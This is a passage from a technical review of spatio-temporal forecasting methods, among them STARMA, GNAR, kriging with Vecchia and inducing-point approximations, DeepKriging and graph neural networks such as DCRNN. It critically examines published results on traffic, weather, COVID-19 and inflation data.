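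The VAR's error of 1.72 on the same day was about six times that of the model without neighbours. Most of the improvement over the VAR therefore came from dropping coefficients, and very little from the spatial structure. In an earlier study of major roads in Athens, Kamarianakis and Prastacos (2003) found no significant difference between ARIMA, a VAR with moving-average terms and a STARMA model with differencing. All three did better than the historical average.

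### Choosing W, and what happens when it is wrong

Contiguity is the simplest basis for $W$. Each of a site's $m$ adjoining areas gets a weight of $1/m$. Sites at the edge of a map have fewer neighbours than sites in the middle. Wang and Andrews note that on a square grid where diagonal cells count as neighbours, an interior cell has eight neighbours and a corner cell has three. An average of three readings is noisier than an average of eight, but STARMA applies the same coefficient to both.

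Weights based on distance suit sites that are points, such as road detectors. The analyst has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance and where they stop, and can do this by comparing forecast errors. Nason and colleagues, for example, linked hospital trusts within 120 km of each other because that cut-off gave the lowest prediction error. For traffic, the weights can also reflect how vehicles move. In a model for Beijing, Min and colleagues (2009) based the weights on the shares of vehicles turning left, turning right and going straight on at the upstream junction, and updated them as those shares changed.

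A wrong $W$ can make the model use the wrong neighbours. Suppose that in the three-detector example disturbances travel only from site 3 towards site 1, as jams travel upstream. Site 3 is then the only neighbour that affects site 2, whose forecast should be $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.6$. The symmetric $W$ gives 1.2 because it also gives weight to the 4 mph deviation at site 1.

Including too many neighbours is also a problem. Suppose a site depends on only one neighbour, and $W$ averages that neighbour with $m-1$ unrelated sites that vary just as much. The average then explains only $1/m$ of the variance that the right neighbour would explain alone. With ten sites in the average, 90% of the possible gain is lost. Least squares limits the harm from a completely irrelevant $W$ by setting the neighbour coefficient close to zero, which leaves something close to an ordinary autoregression.

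A large neighbour coefficient doesn't show that $W$ is right, though. If a storm slows traffic across a whole city, almost any group of detectors carries information about the storm, including a randomly chosen group.

An alternative is to base the weights on how similarly the sites behave. Otranto (2026), in *Clustering Methods for Identifying and Modelling Areas with Similar Temperature Variations*, tried this with GSTAR-type models of annual temperatures in 168 countries from 1901 to 2022. One similarity measure counts the years in which two countries' temperatures moved in opposite directions. For $d$ such years, the weight before normalisation is $(168-d)/168$. Models with similarity weights forecast better than the model with contiguity weights, and the measure based on opposite movements did best.

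This formula doesn't separate countries very sharply. Two countries with unrelated ups and downs would move in opposite directions in about 60 of the 121 year-to-year changes and would still get a weight of 0.64, compared with 0.88 for a pair that moved in opposite directions in 20. The neighbourhood average is therefore close to a world average unless the weights outside a country's cluster are zero, as they are in three of Otranto's six matrices. The paper's definition of the distances also uses data up to the end of the record, so a strict test would require recomputing them from the training years alone.

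The most ambitious approach is to estimate every entry of $W$ from the data. With $N$ sites there are $N(N-1)$ weights to estimate, a problem the VAR shares. The LASSO makes this manageable by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Nyabuto, Otto and Okhrin (2025), in *Estimation of Spatial and Temporal Autoregressive Effects using LASSO*, tested this on simulated grids of 4 to 25 sites. With 25 sites, the typical error in a weight fell from 0.023 with 50 time points to 0.012 with 200. However, a single fit with 25 sites and 200 time points took 26 hours on average, so their algorithm is unrealistic for a network like METR-LA.

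Individual links are also hard to identify. The method can miss a link from A to B, add false links from A to C and from C to B, and still fit almost as well. Nyabuto and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting single weights.

They then applied the method to hourly particulate pollution at 26 stations in Bavaria. Their model had a mean squared error of 70.8, against 327.8 for a VAR, but this is weak evidence that it forecasts better, because its equation uses the other stations' readings from the same hour, which a forecaster wouldn't have yet. The VAR's error is also suspiciously high. The variance of the data was about 343, so the VAR was barely better than always predicting the mean, which is odd for pollution readings one hour apart.

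### GNAR: the network version

Generalised network autoregression (GNAR) defines neighbours by the links of a network. A site's first ring contains the sites directly linked to it, and ring $r$ contains those whose shortest path to it has $r$ links. In the standard version, each site has its own coefficients on its own past, while all sites share the coefficients on the rings. Another version shares all the coefficients across sites, which amounts to STAR on a network. The coefficient counts for 207 sites with one time lag and one ring are as follows.

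| Model | Own-past coefficients | Neighbour coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 207 | 42,642 | 42,849 |
| GSTAR | 207 | 207 | 414 |
| GNAR, standard | 207 | 1 | 208 |
| STAR, or GNAR with everything shared | 1 | 1 | 2 |

GNAR also handles missing data well. If site 1 in the three-detector line stops reporting, site 2's neighbourhood average uses site 3 with a weight of 1. The same reweighting allows the network to change over time as sites open and close.

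Knight and colleagues choose the number of lags and rings with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which works like the AIC but usually penalises extra coefficients more heavily. For wind speeds at 102 weather stations in England and Wales, models with neighbours out to the fifth or sixth ring had the best BIC. In the model they then fitted, the coefficient was 0.11 on the third ring and only 0.02 on the first, so the nearest stations weren't the most useful.

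The comparison most favourable to GNAR uses COVID-19 data. Nason and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the daily number of patients in mechanical ventilation beds at 140 English hospital trusts over 452 days. They forecast each of the last ten days from the days before it and added up the squared errors over all trusts. They then did the same for day-to-day changes. Forecasting a change is equivalent to forecasting the next level, so the two columns of errors are comparable.

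| Model, one lag | Coefficients (levels) | Error, fitted to levels | Error, fitted to changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNAR, everything shared | 2 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| VAR | 19,600 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| VAR without its weak coefficients | 3,773 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| VAR with a LASSO-type penalty | 3,089 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| Separate AR(1) for each trust | 140 | 87.4 | 7.8 |

GNAR with two coefficients had a 40% lower error than the full VAR. Much of that gap is expected from a record this short. The VAR fits 140 coefficients per trust to about 442 training days, which multiplies its squared error by 1.47 under the earlier rule of thumb. On the day-to-day changes, the VAR's error was 1.45 times that of the separate autoregressions.

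The neighbours can't explain why the separate autoregressions had an error of 87.4, twelve times GNAR's. GNAR's fitted coefficients were 0.95 on a trust's own last value and only 0.043 on its neighbours, too small to make that much difference. Something must have gone wrong with the autoregressions on levels, since those fitted to changes matched GNAR. Comparing the best version of each, GNAR's error was 7.4 against 7.8 for the autoregressions. That is an advantage of about 5%, over ten days on which the errors had a standard deviation of roughly 3. Persistence would have been a useful extra baseline, since a coefficient of 0.95 is already close to it.

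### When the selected model drops the neighbours

Some data come with no obvious network. For the economic growth of 35 countries, Knight and colleagues generated 10,000 random networks and kept the one that best predicted the second-to-last year of the record. With this network, they used the BIC to select a GNAR model with four coefficients. Its squared error in the final year, summed over the countries, was 5.7, compared with 8.1 for separate autoregressions and 26.2 for a VAR. The VAR had an extra disadvantage because its software couldn't handle missing values, so the researchers had to fill a fifth of the table with zeros.

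They then repeated the exercise for forecasts two years ahead. This time the model selected by BIC had no neighbour terms, only two autoregressive coefficients shared by all countries. Its error in the final year was 8.1, against 11.3 for the separate autoregressions.

The GNAR model's final-year error was 29% lower than that of the separate autoregressions in both exercises, although it used neighbours in only one. The gain therefore most likely comes from sharing coefficients across countries, which doesn't require any links between them. Pooling the data this way helps, as it does for global neural networks, because each country had at most 52 years of data. The exact percentages are uncertain because the models were tested on only one year.

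Nason and Palasciano (2025) tested random networks over a much longer period in *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR*. Their 114 monthly series cover overall UK inflation and the inflation rates of its components, such as transport and food. Each month from 2010 to 2024, they ranked 10,000 random networks by how well each had predicted overall inflation over the previous 30 months, then used the best ones to forecast up to a year ahead. The ranking used only past months, so the forecasts were tested on data that hadn't influenced the choice of networks.

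Their benchmark was an average of three autoregressions with 2, 13 and 25 lags, which had a root mean squared error of 0.37 percentage points at one month and 2.51 at twelve. The best network forecasts averaged several GNAR models over the five top networks, with separate coefficients for each series, as in GSTAR. These forecasts had errors 14% to 17% below the benchmark at horizons from one month to a year. A simpler one-ring model with shared coefficients, a single network and a number of lags chosen by the BIC had an error 8% above the benchmark at one month.

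Nason and Palasciano also compared their forecasts with the Bank of England's since late 2019. The Bank's forecasts were much more accurate up to three months ahead. At one month, the Bank's error was 0.17 percentage points, while a typical averaged GNAR model's was 0.61. At four to six months, the same GNAR model had errors of 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for the Bank.

The results at longer horizons need some caution. The GNAR model's error falls from 0.84 at three months to 0.32 at four, although forecasts normally get less accurate further ahead. The error probably falls because the Bank only recently extended its published forecasts from three months to six, so the comparison beyond three months covers fewer and different dates.

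Nason and Palasciano also tried basing $W$ on inflation's natural network, the tree in which statisticians combine prices for individual items into groups and then into the overall index. This worked badly because the weighted average of the index's components is nearly the index itself, so the neighbour term added almost no new information and made the estimates unstable. Dense random networks failed for a similar reason, and the best random networks usually gave overall inflation only three or four neighbours. In this application, the networks are a way to search for a few useful predictors of one series rather than a map of how changes spread between sites.

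### Counts and other non-normal data

When counts are small, all of these models can forecast impossible values, such as a negative number of infections. Like ARIMA, they also assume that the size of the noise is constant, but a district with 100 expected cases usually has larger random swings than one with two. Taking the logarithm of the count plus one, as in the COVID-19 study, is a partial remedy.

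Maletz, Fokianos and Fried (2026), in *glmSTARMA*, present an R package that models the counts directly. In its log-linear Poisson version, the expected count $\mu_{t,i}$ at each site depends on past counts through

$$\log \mu_t = \delta + \sum_{k}\sum_{\ell}\beta_{k\ell}\,W^{(\ell)}\log(y_{t-k}+1) + \sum_{k}\sum_{\ell}\alpha_{k\ell}\,W^{(\ell)}\log\mu_{t-k}.$$

Here $y_t$ holds the raw counts. The last sum feeds earlier expected counts back into the model, giving it a longer memory with few coefficients, much as moving-average terms do in STARMA. Suppose a district had 7 cases last week and each of its neighbours had 3, with $\delta = 0.2$, an own coefficient of 0.5, a neighbour coefficient of 0.3 and no feedback. Then $\log\mu = 0.2 + 0.5\log 8 + 0.3\log 4 \approx 1.66$, and the forecast is 5.2 cases. The forecast can't fall below zero because the exponential function is always positive.

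A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but real case counts often vary more than that, so the package also offers the negative binomial distribution. It can also model the spread of the counts with a second equation of the same form, so that high uncertainty in one district can raise the forecast uncertainty in neighbouring districts. As in STARMA, the user has to supply $W$, which stays the same throughout the record.

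## How does kriging forecast, and where does it fall short?

Kriging replaces the spatial weight matrix with a covariance function, which gives the covariance of any two measurements from their separation in space and time. The function applies to every place and moment, so kriging can also forecast for a stretch of road without a detector.

Kriging usually models the data as a Gaussian process, in which the values at any finite set of places and times have a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a covariance function specify the process completely. Machine-learning researchers call the same calculation Gaussian-process regression.

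### From covariances to a forecast

Let $z$ be a list of $n$ measurements and $y_0$ the value to predict, all written as deviations from their means. Kriging predicts $y_0$ with a weighted sum $w^\top z$, whose expected squared error is

$$E(y_0 - w^\top z)^2 = C_0 - 2\,w^\top c + w^\top \Sigma\, w.$$

Here $C_0$ is the variance of $y_0$, $c$ lists its covariances with the measurements, and the $n \times n$ matrix $\Sigma$ holds the covariances of the measurements with each other. The error is smallest when $\Sigma w = c$, which gives the kriging mean and variance:

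$$\hat y_0 = c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z, \qquad \text{variance} = C_0 - c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c.$$

Suppose speeds at two detectors and on the stretch of road between them vary around their normal level with a standard deviation of 10 mph. The speed on the stretch has a correlation of 0.7 with the speed at each detector, and the speeds at the two detectors have a correlation of 0.6. Solving $\Sigma w = c$ gives each detector a weight of $0.7/1.6 \approx 0.44$. If both detectors read 10 mph below normal, the estimate for the stretch is 8.75 mph below normal, and its error has a standard deviation of 6.2 mph.

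Forecasting half an hour ahead requires changing only $c$. If correlations are multiplied by 0.9 with each five-minute step, every entry of $c$ is multiplied by $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. The forecast is then about 4.7 mph below normal, with a standard deviation of 9.1 mph.

The measurements $z$ don't appear in the variance formula, so as long as the same detectors are reporting, the forecast has the same spread on a quiet morning as just after a crash.

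### Three ways to treat the mean

Simple kriging treats the mean as known. Ordinary kriging treats it as an unknown constant and estimates it from the same data. Universal kriging makes it a regression on known variables, such as the time of day or a weather station's elevation. If $z$ now holds the raw measurements, $X$ the variables for each measurement and $x_0$ those for the target, the universal kriging forecast is

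$$\hat y_0 = x_0^\top\hat\beta + c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z - X\hat\beta), \qquad \hat\beta = (X^\top\Sigma^{-1}X)^{-1}X^\top\Sigma^{-1}z.$$

Ordinary kriging is the special case in which $X$ is a column of ones. The formula for $\hat\beta$, called generalised least squares, gives less weight to measurements that repeat each other. If two neighbouring detectors have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is uncorrelated with both, the neighbours each get 26% of the weight in the estimated mean and the third gets 49%.

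### How space and time combine

The simplest covariance function for space and time is separable: it is the product of a function of space and a function of time. If two sites have a correlation of 0.6 at the same moment, and each site has a correlation of 0.9 with itself one time step later, the correlation between one site now and the other one time step later is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$.

Separable functions are convenient because the product of two valid covariance functions is always valid, while an arbitrary formula could imply a negative variance. However, Rougier (2017) explains in *A representation theorem for stochastic processes with separable covariance functions* that they force the correlation over time to be the same at every site. Cressie and Huang (1999) concluded that such a function "does not model space-time interaction". For example, a heatwave covering half a continent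 lasts much longer than a local shower, but under a separable covariance function, broad and local patterns fade at the same rate.

Gneiting (2002) proposed a family of nonseparable functions, which Gyger, Furrer and Sigrist (2026), in *Scalable non-separable spatio-temporal Gaussian process models*, use to forecast weather. For sites a distance $h$ apart and a time lag $u$, one member of the family is

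$$C(h,u) = \frac{\sigma^2}{g(u)^{\delta+\gamma}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{b\,h}{g(u)^{\gamma/2}}\right), \qquad g(u) = 1 + a|u|^{2\alpha}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ ranges from 0 to 1, and the function is separable when $\gamma = 0$. When $\gamma > 0$, a time lag shrinks the effective distance between sites, so broad patterns last longer than local ones. For example, when $g(u) = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$, sites 100 km apart have the spatial correlation of sites 50 km apart.

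This function still cannot represent direction, because it depends only on the sizes of $h$ and $u$. It gives the same correlation between site A now and site B later as between B now and A later. Traffic jams that always move upstream break this symmetry, and so does weather that usually arrives from the west.

### When the neighbours get zero weight

If the covariance is separable, the mean is known, the readings contain no noise and all sites report at the same times, the best forecast for a site gives no weight to readings from neighbouring sites.

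To see why, first forecast site $i$ from its own past alone. Let $T$ hold the covariances over time between the observed steps and $\tau$ those between the observed steps and the target step, so the kriging weights $v$ satisfy $Tv = \tau$. The covariance between this forecast's error and the reading at any site $j$ in any step $l$ is

$$S_{ij}\Big(\tau_l - \sum_k v_k T_{kl}\Big) = S_{ij} \times 0 = 0,$$

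where $S_{ij}$ is the spatial covariance between the two sites. The error is therefore uncorrelated with every reading at every site, so adding the neighbours' readings can't reduce it.

With the two sites above, the weights for forecasting A one step ahead must satisfy $w_A + 0.6\,w_B = 0.9$ and $0.6\,w_A + w_B = 0.54$. The solution is $w_A = 0.9$ and $w_B = 0$. B's reading has a correlation of 0.54 with A's next value, but only because both are correlated with A's present value, which the forecaster already has.

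Geostatisticians call this property autokrigeability. In *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction*, Bonilla, Chai and Williams derived it independently for machine learning, where they hoped to share information between related prediction tasks. They stress that it fails if the observations are noisy. The table shows how the forecast for A, based only on the latest reading from each site, changes when each assumption is relaxed. Error variances are fractions of the variance of the true values.

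| Assumptions | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error variance | Error variance without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, no noise | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Separable, with noise making up 20% of each reading's variance | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Broad patterns outlast local ones (cross-correlation 0.60 instead of 0.54) | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| Disturbances travel from B to A (cross-correlation 0.70) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

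When the readings are noisy, B's reading helps because it gives a second, indirect measurement of conditions at A. In this example, that lowers the error variance by only 3%, as does the kind of nonseparability in Gneiting's function. Movement from B to A lowers the error variance by 21%, but Gneiting's symmetric function can't represent that movement.

Neighbours are also useful when readings are missing. If A's latest reading is missing but its previous one is available, the noise-free separable model gives B's latest reading a weight of 0.54, and B's readings lower the error variance by 16%. Chen, Fan and Wang (2026), in *When is multivariate kriging worthwhile?*, argue that this helps explain why earlier comparisons of joint and separate kriging disagreed, since many used data with every quantity measured at the same points, where joint kriging has little benefit. They also show that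 data from other series can improve a forecast even with no weight in it, because they improve the estimates of shared covariance parameters. Global models benefit from pooling sites in the same way.

### Back to AR(1), and back to the mean

When the neighbours get no weight, kriging is a single-series method. Suppose the covariance over time is exponential, $C(u) = \sigma^2 e^{-|u|/\theta}$, and readings arrive at equal intervals. The correlation at lag $k$ is then $\phi^k$ with $\phi = e^{-1/\theta}$, the same as for an AR(1). The kriging forecast $h$ steps ahead is the mean plus $\phi^h$ times the latest reading's deviation from it. Earlier readings get no weight, because the covariance of the forecast error with a reading $k$ steps before the latest one is proportional to $\phi^{h+k} - \phi^h\phi^k = 0$.

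With $\phi = 0.9$, this is the AR(1) forecast from the ARIMA example, in which 28% of the current deviation remains after twelve steps. The two-site process is also a VAR, with 0.9 on the diagonal of its coefficient matrix and zeros elsewhere. Its noise is correlated between the sites, but that doesn't improve the forecast because future noise hasn't been observed.

More generally, if the covariance fades to zero as the time lag grows, so does every entry of $c$. The forecast then returns to the mean, and its error variance rises to the variance of the process. A nonseparable covariance or a denser network of sites may slow this but can't prevent it. At long horizons, the accuracy of kriging therefore depends mostly on its mean function. A kriging model of traffic needs the time of day in that function as much as ARIMA needs it.

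### The cost of exact kriging

Solving $\Sigma w = c$ takes work proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by eight. METR-LA has about 5 million training readings. Their covariance matrix would have 25 trillion entries and take up about 200 terabytes.

A forecast doesn't have to use all of these readings. The last hour of METR-LA has only 2,484, few enough for an exact calculation. Estimating the covariance parameters is harder, because exact maximum likelihood requires the full matrix at every trial value. If the table is complete and the covariance is separable, the calculation is faster because the matrix splits into a $207 \times 207$ part for space and another for time. But under the same conditions, kriging without noise gives the neighbours zero weight.

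Vecchia's approximation, from 1988, also works for nonseparable covariance functions. The joint density of all the readings equals the density of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on, with each reading conditioned on all the earlier ones. Vecchia's method conditions each reading on only a few of the earlier ones, often 30. This replaces one $n \times n$ matrix with many $30 \times 30$ ones, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of readings, $n$. GpGp, a widely used R package, uses this method.

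The result depends on which 30 readings the method keeps. It isn't obvious whether yesterday's reading at the same station is "nearer" than today's reading 200 km away. Gyger and colleagues choose the readings with the highest correlation under the current covariance estimate. They tested this on simulated data from *The Second Competition on Spatial Statistics for Large Datasets* (Abdulah, Alamri and colleagues, 2022). In one data set with short-range spatial correlation and readings missing at random, exact kriging had a root mean squared error of 0.610. Vecchia's approximation had an error of 0.616 when it chose neighbours by correlation and 0.708 when it chose them by distance.

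Another remedy uses inducing points, a few hundred well-placed points in space and time, and assumes that readings are related only through the process's values at those points. This captures broad patterns but blurs local ones. On the same simulated data, 500 inducing points gave an error of 0.89, hardly better than the 0.95 expected from always predicting the mean. Gyger and colleagues also use a hybrid that models the broad pattern with inducing points and the remainder with Vecchia's approximation.

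A third approach processes the observations in time order. With an exponential covariance, the past adds nothing to a forecast once the present state of all the sites is known. A Kalman filter can therefore move through the record one step at a time, updating its estimate of the current state and the uncertainty around it. The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps and the cube of the number of sites, which is manageable for 207 detectors. Särkkä, Solin and Hartikainen (2013) extended the method to a wider range of covariance functions. However, Feng, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *STACI* that much of the research on fast space-time approximations assumes a stationary and separable covariance.

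### Daily weather across the United States

Gyger and colleagues tested these approximations on daily maximum temperature and rainfall at 3,057 weather stations in the contiguous United States over 608 days, from January 2024 to August 2025. They excluded about a quarter of the stations from training, which left 0.8 to 1.3 million readings. From 1 January 2025, they made new forecasts every day, up to five days ahead for temperature and three for rain, and re-estimated the covariance parameters every month.

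The mean was a regression on variables such as elevation, distance to the coast, climate zone and season, plus each place's 30-year average for temperature. The table gives the root mean squared error for temperature in °C, averaged over the five days.

| Method | Stations with a history | Withheld stations | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchia, neighbours by distance | 2.81 | 2.83 | 14 min |
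| Vecchia, neighbours by correlation | 2.75 | 2.76 | 26 min |
| Inducing points, standard placement | 3.42 | 3.45 | 21 min |
| Inducing points, placed separately in space and time | 3.29 | 3.31 | 22 min |
| Hybrid | 2.74 | 2.75 | 109 min |

The hybrid's error was only 0.4% higher at the withheld stations than at stations with a history. For rain, its mean absolute error on wet days was 1.9% higher. The regression probably explains much of this small gap, since it gave the model a good estimate of the normal temperature even at withheld stations. Traffic forecasts would rarely have the same help, because few roads without a detector have a 30-year average speed on record.

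For temperature, the Vecchia and hybrid methods clearly beat both persistence and the regression on its own at every horizon. They did worse than the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, the US government's physics-based forecast on a 3 km grid. That comparison covers only one and two days ahead, the only horizons with archived forecasts. For rainfall, the best Gaussian-process models did better than the physics-based forecast. Gyger and colleagues suggest that rain varies too much locally for the nearest grid cell to represent a station well.

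Neither assumption behind the zero-weight result holds in this application. The estimated noise made up about 20% of the temperature variance left after the regression, and $\gamma$ was close to 1, its most nonseparable value. Neighbours should therefore help even at stations with a history. The study can't show how much, because its only forecast based on a station's own past was persistence. A separate ARIMA model for each station would have been a more informative comparison.

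### One covariance function for the whole map

Most kriging models also assume the covariance function is stationary, so that two sites 50 km apart have the same correlation in the mountains as on the plains. Gyger and colleagues checked this assumption by refitting their temperature model to each of three regions. The central and eastern estimates were close to the national ones, but in the West, correlation extended over longer distances and the interaction between space and time was weaker.

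Vu, Shao and colleagues (2025) present *deepspat*, an R package that relaxes the stationarity assumption by warping the map. It stretches some areas and compresses others until a single stationary function fits, and it can also warp the time axis. For forecasting, warping the map is probably more useful than warping time, because a time warp has to be extrapolated beyond the end of the record.

Feng and colleagues used a neural network to learn extra coordinates for each place and time, so that two nearby points can be far apart in the enlarged space. On 1.2 million simulated sea-surface heights, their best version had a root mean squared error of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for a stationary model with inducing points. A version with a different network had an error of 0.46, so allowing for nonstationarity didn't guarantee an improvement. The test points were a random sample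 from the same ten days as the training data, so this tested interpolation rather than forecasting.

### DeepKriging

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepKriging*, move further from the Gaussian process. They note that kriging is no longer optimal for data that aren't normally distributed, and that its variance is then often too small. Their alternative starts from the shape of the kriging formula. Seen as a function of the target location $s_0$, the prediction is

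$$\hat y(s_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, C(s_0, s_i), \qquad a = \Sigma^{-1}z,$$

a sum of bumps, one centred on each measurement. DeepKriging uses fixed bumps centred on regular grids instead, with fine grids for local detail and coarse ones for broad patterns. Four grids on a two-dimensional map give 7,159 bumps. Their heights at a location, together with any other known variables, are the inputs to a neural network trained to predict the measurement there. There is no covariance matrix to invert, and the prediction no longer has to be linear in the data.

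Nag, Sun and Reich (2023), in *Spatio-temporal DeepKriging for Interpolation and Probabilistic Forecasting*, add bump-shaped functions along the time axis. These help fill gaps in the record but can't produce forecasts, because there are no measurements after the record ends to learn from. They therefore forecast in two stages. One network fills in a complete series at the chosen site, and a second learns to predict the next value of that series from recent ones. The second is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. A convolutional version, QConvLSTM, also uses the filled-in values on a small grid around the site.

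The method won the space-time part of Abdulah and colleagues' competition. They simulated the data from a Gaussian process with Gneiting's covariance and a variance of 0.9, at up to 10,000 sites over 100 steps. The table shows the root mean squared errors that Gyger and colleagues report for the larger version. "Missing sites" means estimating the whole series at withheld sites, and "last ten steps" means forecasting those steps at every site.

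| Correlation in the data | Missing sites, GpGp | Missing sites, DeepKriging | Last ten steps, GpGp | Last ten steps, DeepKriging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range in space | 0.277 | 0.537 | 0.905 | 0.523 |
| Moderate | 0.072 | 0.232 | 0.949 | 0.207 |
| Long-range in space | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.651 | 0.047 |

GpGp was far better at interpolation, so DeepKriging won because of its forecasts. Its forecast scores are hard to believe, because kriging with the true covariance has the lowest expected squared error of any method for data from a Gaussian process, and exact kriging had errors of 0.78 to 0.93 when forecasting the smaller data sets. In the short-range data, successive values at a site have a correlation of only 0.5, so even a one-step forecast from the last value has an error of about 0.82. DeepKriging's forecasts were also slightly more accurate than its interpolation, which is odd.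 A problem with the held-out data or the published scores seems more likely than a method that beats the theoretical optimum by this much.

Nag and colleagues also ran their own forecasting test. They simulated 500 time steps at 100 sites from the same kind of process, added a mean that changes over time, and forecast the last five. They fitted a separate automatic ARIMA to each site. To help GpGp, they fitted it to the data without the changing mean and then added the true mean back to its forecasts.

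| Method | Mean squared error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| QConvLSTM | 0.267 | 0.219 |
| ARIMA | 0.277 | 0.278 |
| LSTM without the surrounding grid | 0.392 | 0.523 |
| GpGp | 0.839 | 0.358 |

The deep model and ARIMA are effectively tied, since the standard errors are over twenty times the 0.01 gap between them. The 500 forecasts also provide much less evidence than 500 independent tests would, because they all come from the same five steps of one simulated record. A chance movement shared by many sites therefore affects most of the forecasts.

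GpGp's error of 0.839 is barely better than the 0.9 expected from forecasting the true mean, which GpGp already had. If the data follow one of the competition's settings with the same time steps, nobody should expect an error much below 0.6, which is roughly the five-step average for forecasting from the last value in the setting where successive values are most alike. ARIMA's 0.277 would then mean that these five steps were unusually easy to forecast. If the simulated series were smoother than in that setting, GpGp must have fitted them badly. Under either explanation, this is not a fair test of kriging against ARIMA. Repeating the simulation a few hundred times would have shown which explanation is right.

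Nag and colleagues also tested the methods on real data, forecasting the last five months of a US record of fine-particle pollution that starts in 1999 and has about 1,900 readings a month. QConvLSTM had a mean squared error of 39.4, which was 9% lower than ARIMA's 43.3. The plain LSTM's error was 43.6 and GpGp's was 78.6. QConvLSTM's 90% prediction intervals were also 45% narrower than ARIMA's, with almost the same coverage. But training it took almost 13 minutes per site, or about 17 days for 1,900 sites one after another. The test also covered less than half of a yearly cycle, and without a seasonal baseline it's unclear how much any of the four methods improved on repeating the previous year's values.

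## What do neural forecasters add?

In their standard forms, ARIMA, STARMA, GSTAR and kriging forecast with a weighted sum of past readings, and the weights stay the same whatever the readings are. A neural forecaster replaces this sum with a nonlinear function that usually has over 100,000 parameters. The function uses a window of past readings from every site to forecast all the sites.

A training example is one input window plus the twelve rows that follow it, so METR-LA's 24,000 training rows give almost 24,000 overlapping examples. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, averages the errors over all sites and horizons, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that average. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average and moves to the next batch. Researchers usually end training once the error on the validation rows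 stops falling.

Most of the networks below minimise MAE, so their forecasts are close to the median. Suppose that after a certain pattern of readings, the speed an hour later is 60 mph in 60% of cases and 20 mph in the rest. Minimising MAE gives a forecast of 60 mph, which hides the risk of a jam. Minimising squared error gives the mean, 44 mph, a speed that never occurs.

### Layers that work through time

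A recurrent layer goes through the window one row at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the rows so far. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common choice. Alippi, Zambon and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Deep Learning for Spatiotemporal Time Series Forecasting, Reconstruction and Analysis*, write its update as

$$\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(\Theta_r[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_r)\\
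u_t &= \sigma(\Theta_u[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_u)\\
c_t &= \tanh(\Theta_c[x_t,\ r_t \odot h_{t-1}] + b_c)\\
h_t &= u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-u_t)\odot c_t.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_t$ is the new reading, $h_t$ the hidden state, and the $\Theta$s and $b$s are learned parameters. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate $c_t$, and the update gate $u_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept.

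If the update gate stayed at 0.6 and the candidate always equalled the new reading, the last line would be simple exponential smoothing, with the weights of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144 from the ARIMA example. But the gate in a GRU depends on the data, so it could stay near 0.6 during ordinary fluctuations and fall to 0.1 when the speed collapses, which would move the state 90% of the way to the candidate in one step. An LSTM works on the same principle but has more gates and a separate memory.

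A temporal convolution slides a short filter along the window. A filter with two weights combines each reading with the one before it, using the same weights at every position. Four stacked layers of this kind cover only five readings. Dilated convolutions reach further by skipping readings, so four layers with gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps cover sixteen. Convolutions also train faster than recurrent layers because a computer can process every position in the window at once.

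### DCRNN: a recurrent network on a graph

With these layers alone, each site's forecast depends only on its own window. A graph convolution brings in the neighbours with the same kind of average as STARMA. If each row of $X$ lists one site's features, a basic layer computes

$$Z = a(\tilde W X\, \Theta).$$

The matrix $\tilde W$ averages each site's features with those of its neighbours. The weights $\Theta$, which all sites share, combine the averages into new features. The nonlinear function $a$ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

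DCRNN uses a more elaborate version called diffusion convolution. Li and colleagues picture influence spreading along the roads as a random walk. Dividing each row of $W$ by its sum gives the matrix $D_O^{-1}W$, which holds the probabilities of the walk's next step. The matrix $D_I^{-1}W^\top$ does the same for a walk against the direction of the links. The diffusion convolution of one feature $x$ is

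$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\theta_{k,1}\,(D_O^{-1}W)^k + \theta_{k,2}\,(D_I^{-1}W^\top)^k\right)x.$$

The $k$-th power averages $x$ over the sites a walk can reach in $k$ steps. Li and colleagues chose $K=3$, so the sum covers the site itself, its neighbours and their neighbours.

A separate coefficient for each direction fixes a problem from the STARMA example, where speeds at the three sites were 4, 1 and 0 mph above normal. Jams travelled only from site 3 towards site 1, but a symmetric $W$ raised the forecast for site 2 from 0.6 to 1.2. If $W$ contains only the links in the direction of traffic, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, then at site 2 the forward matrix selects site 3 and the reverse matrix selects site 1. Training can give the forward term a coefficient of 0.3 and the reverse term zero, so the forecast is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0 \times 4 = 0.6$. When Li and colleagues replaced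 the directed graph with an undirected one, the error on METR-LA rose by 1% at fifteen minutes and 6% at an hour.

The full network works as follows.

1. Each gate of a GRU uses a diffusion convolution in place of its ordinary matrix multiplication, so a site's gates respond to its neighbours as well as to its own readings.
2. An encoder with two such layers, each with 64 numbers per site, processes the twelve past rows.
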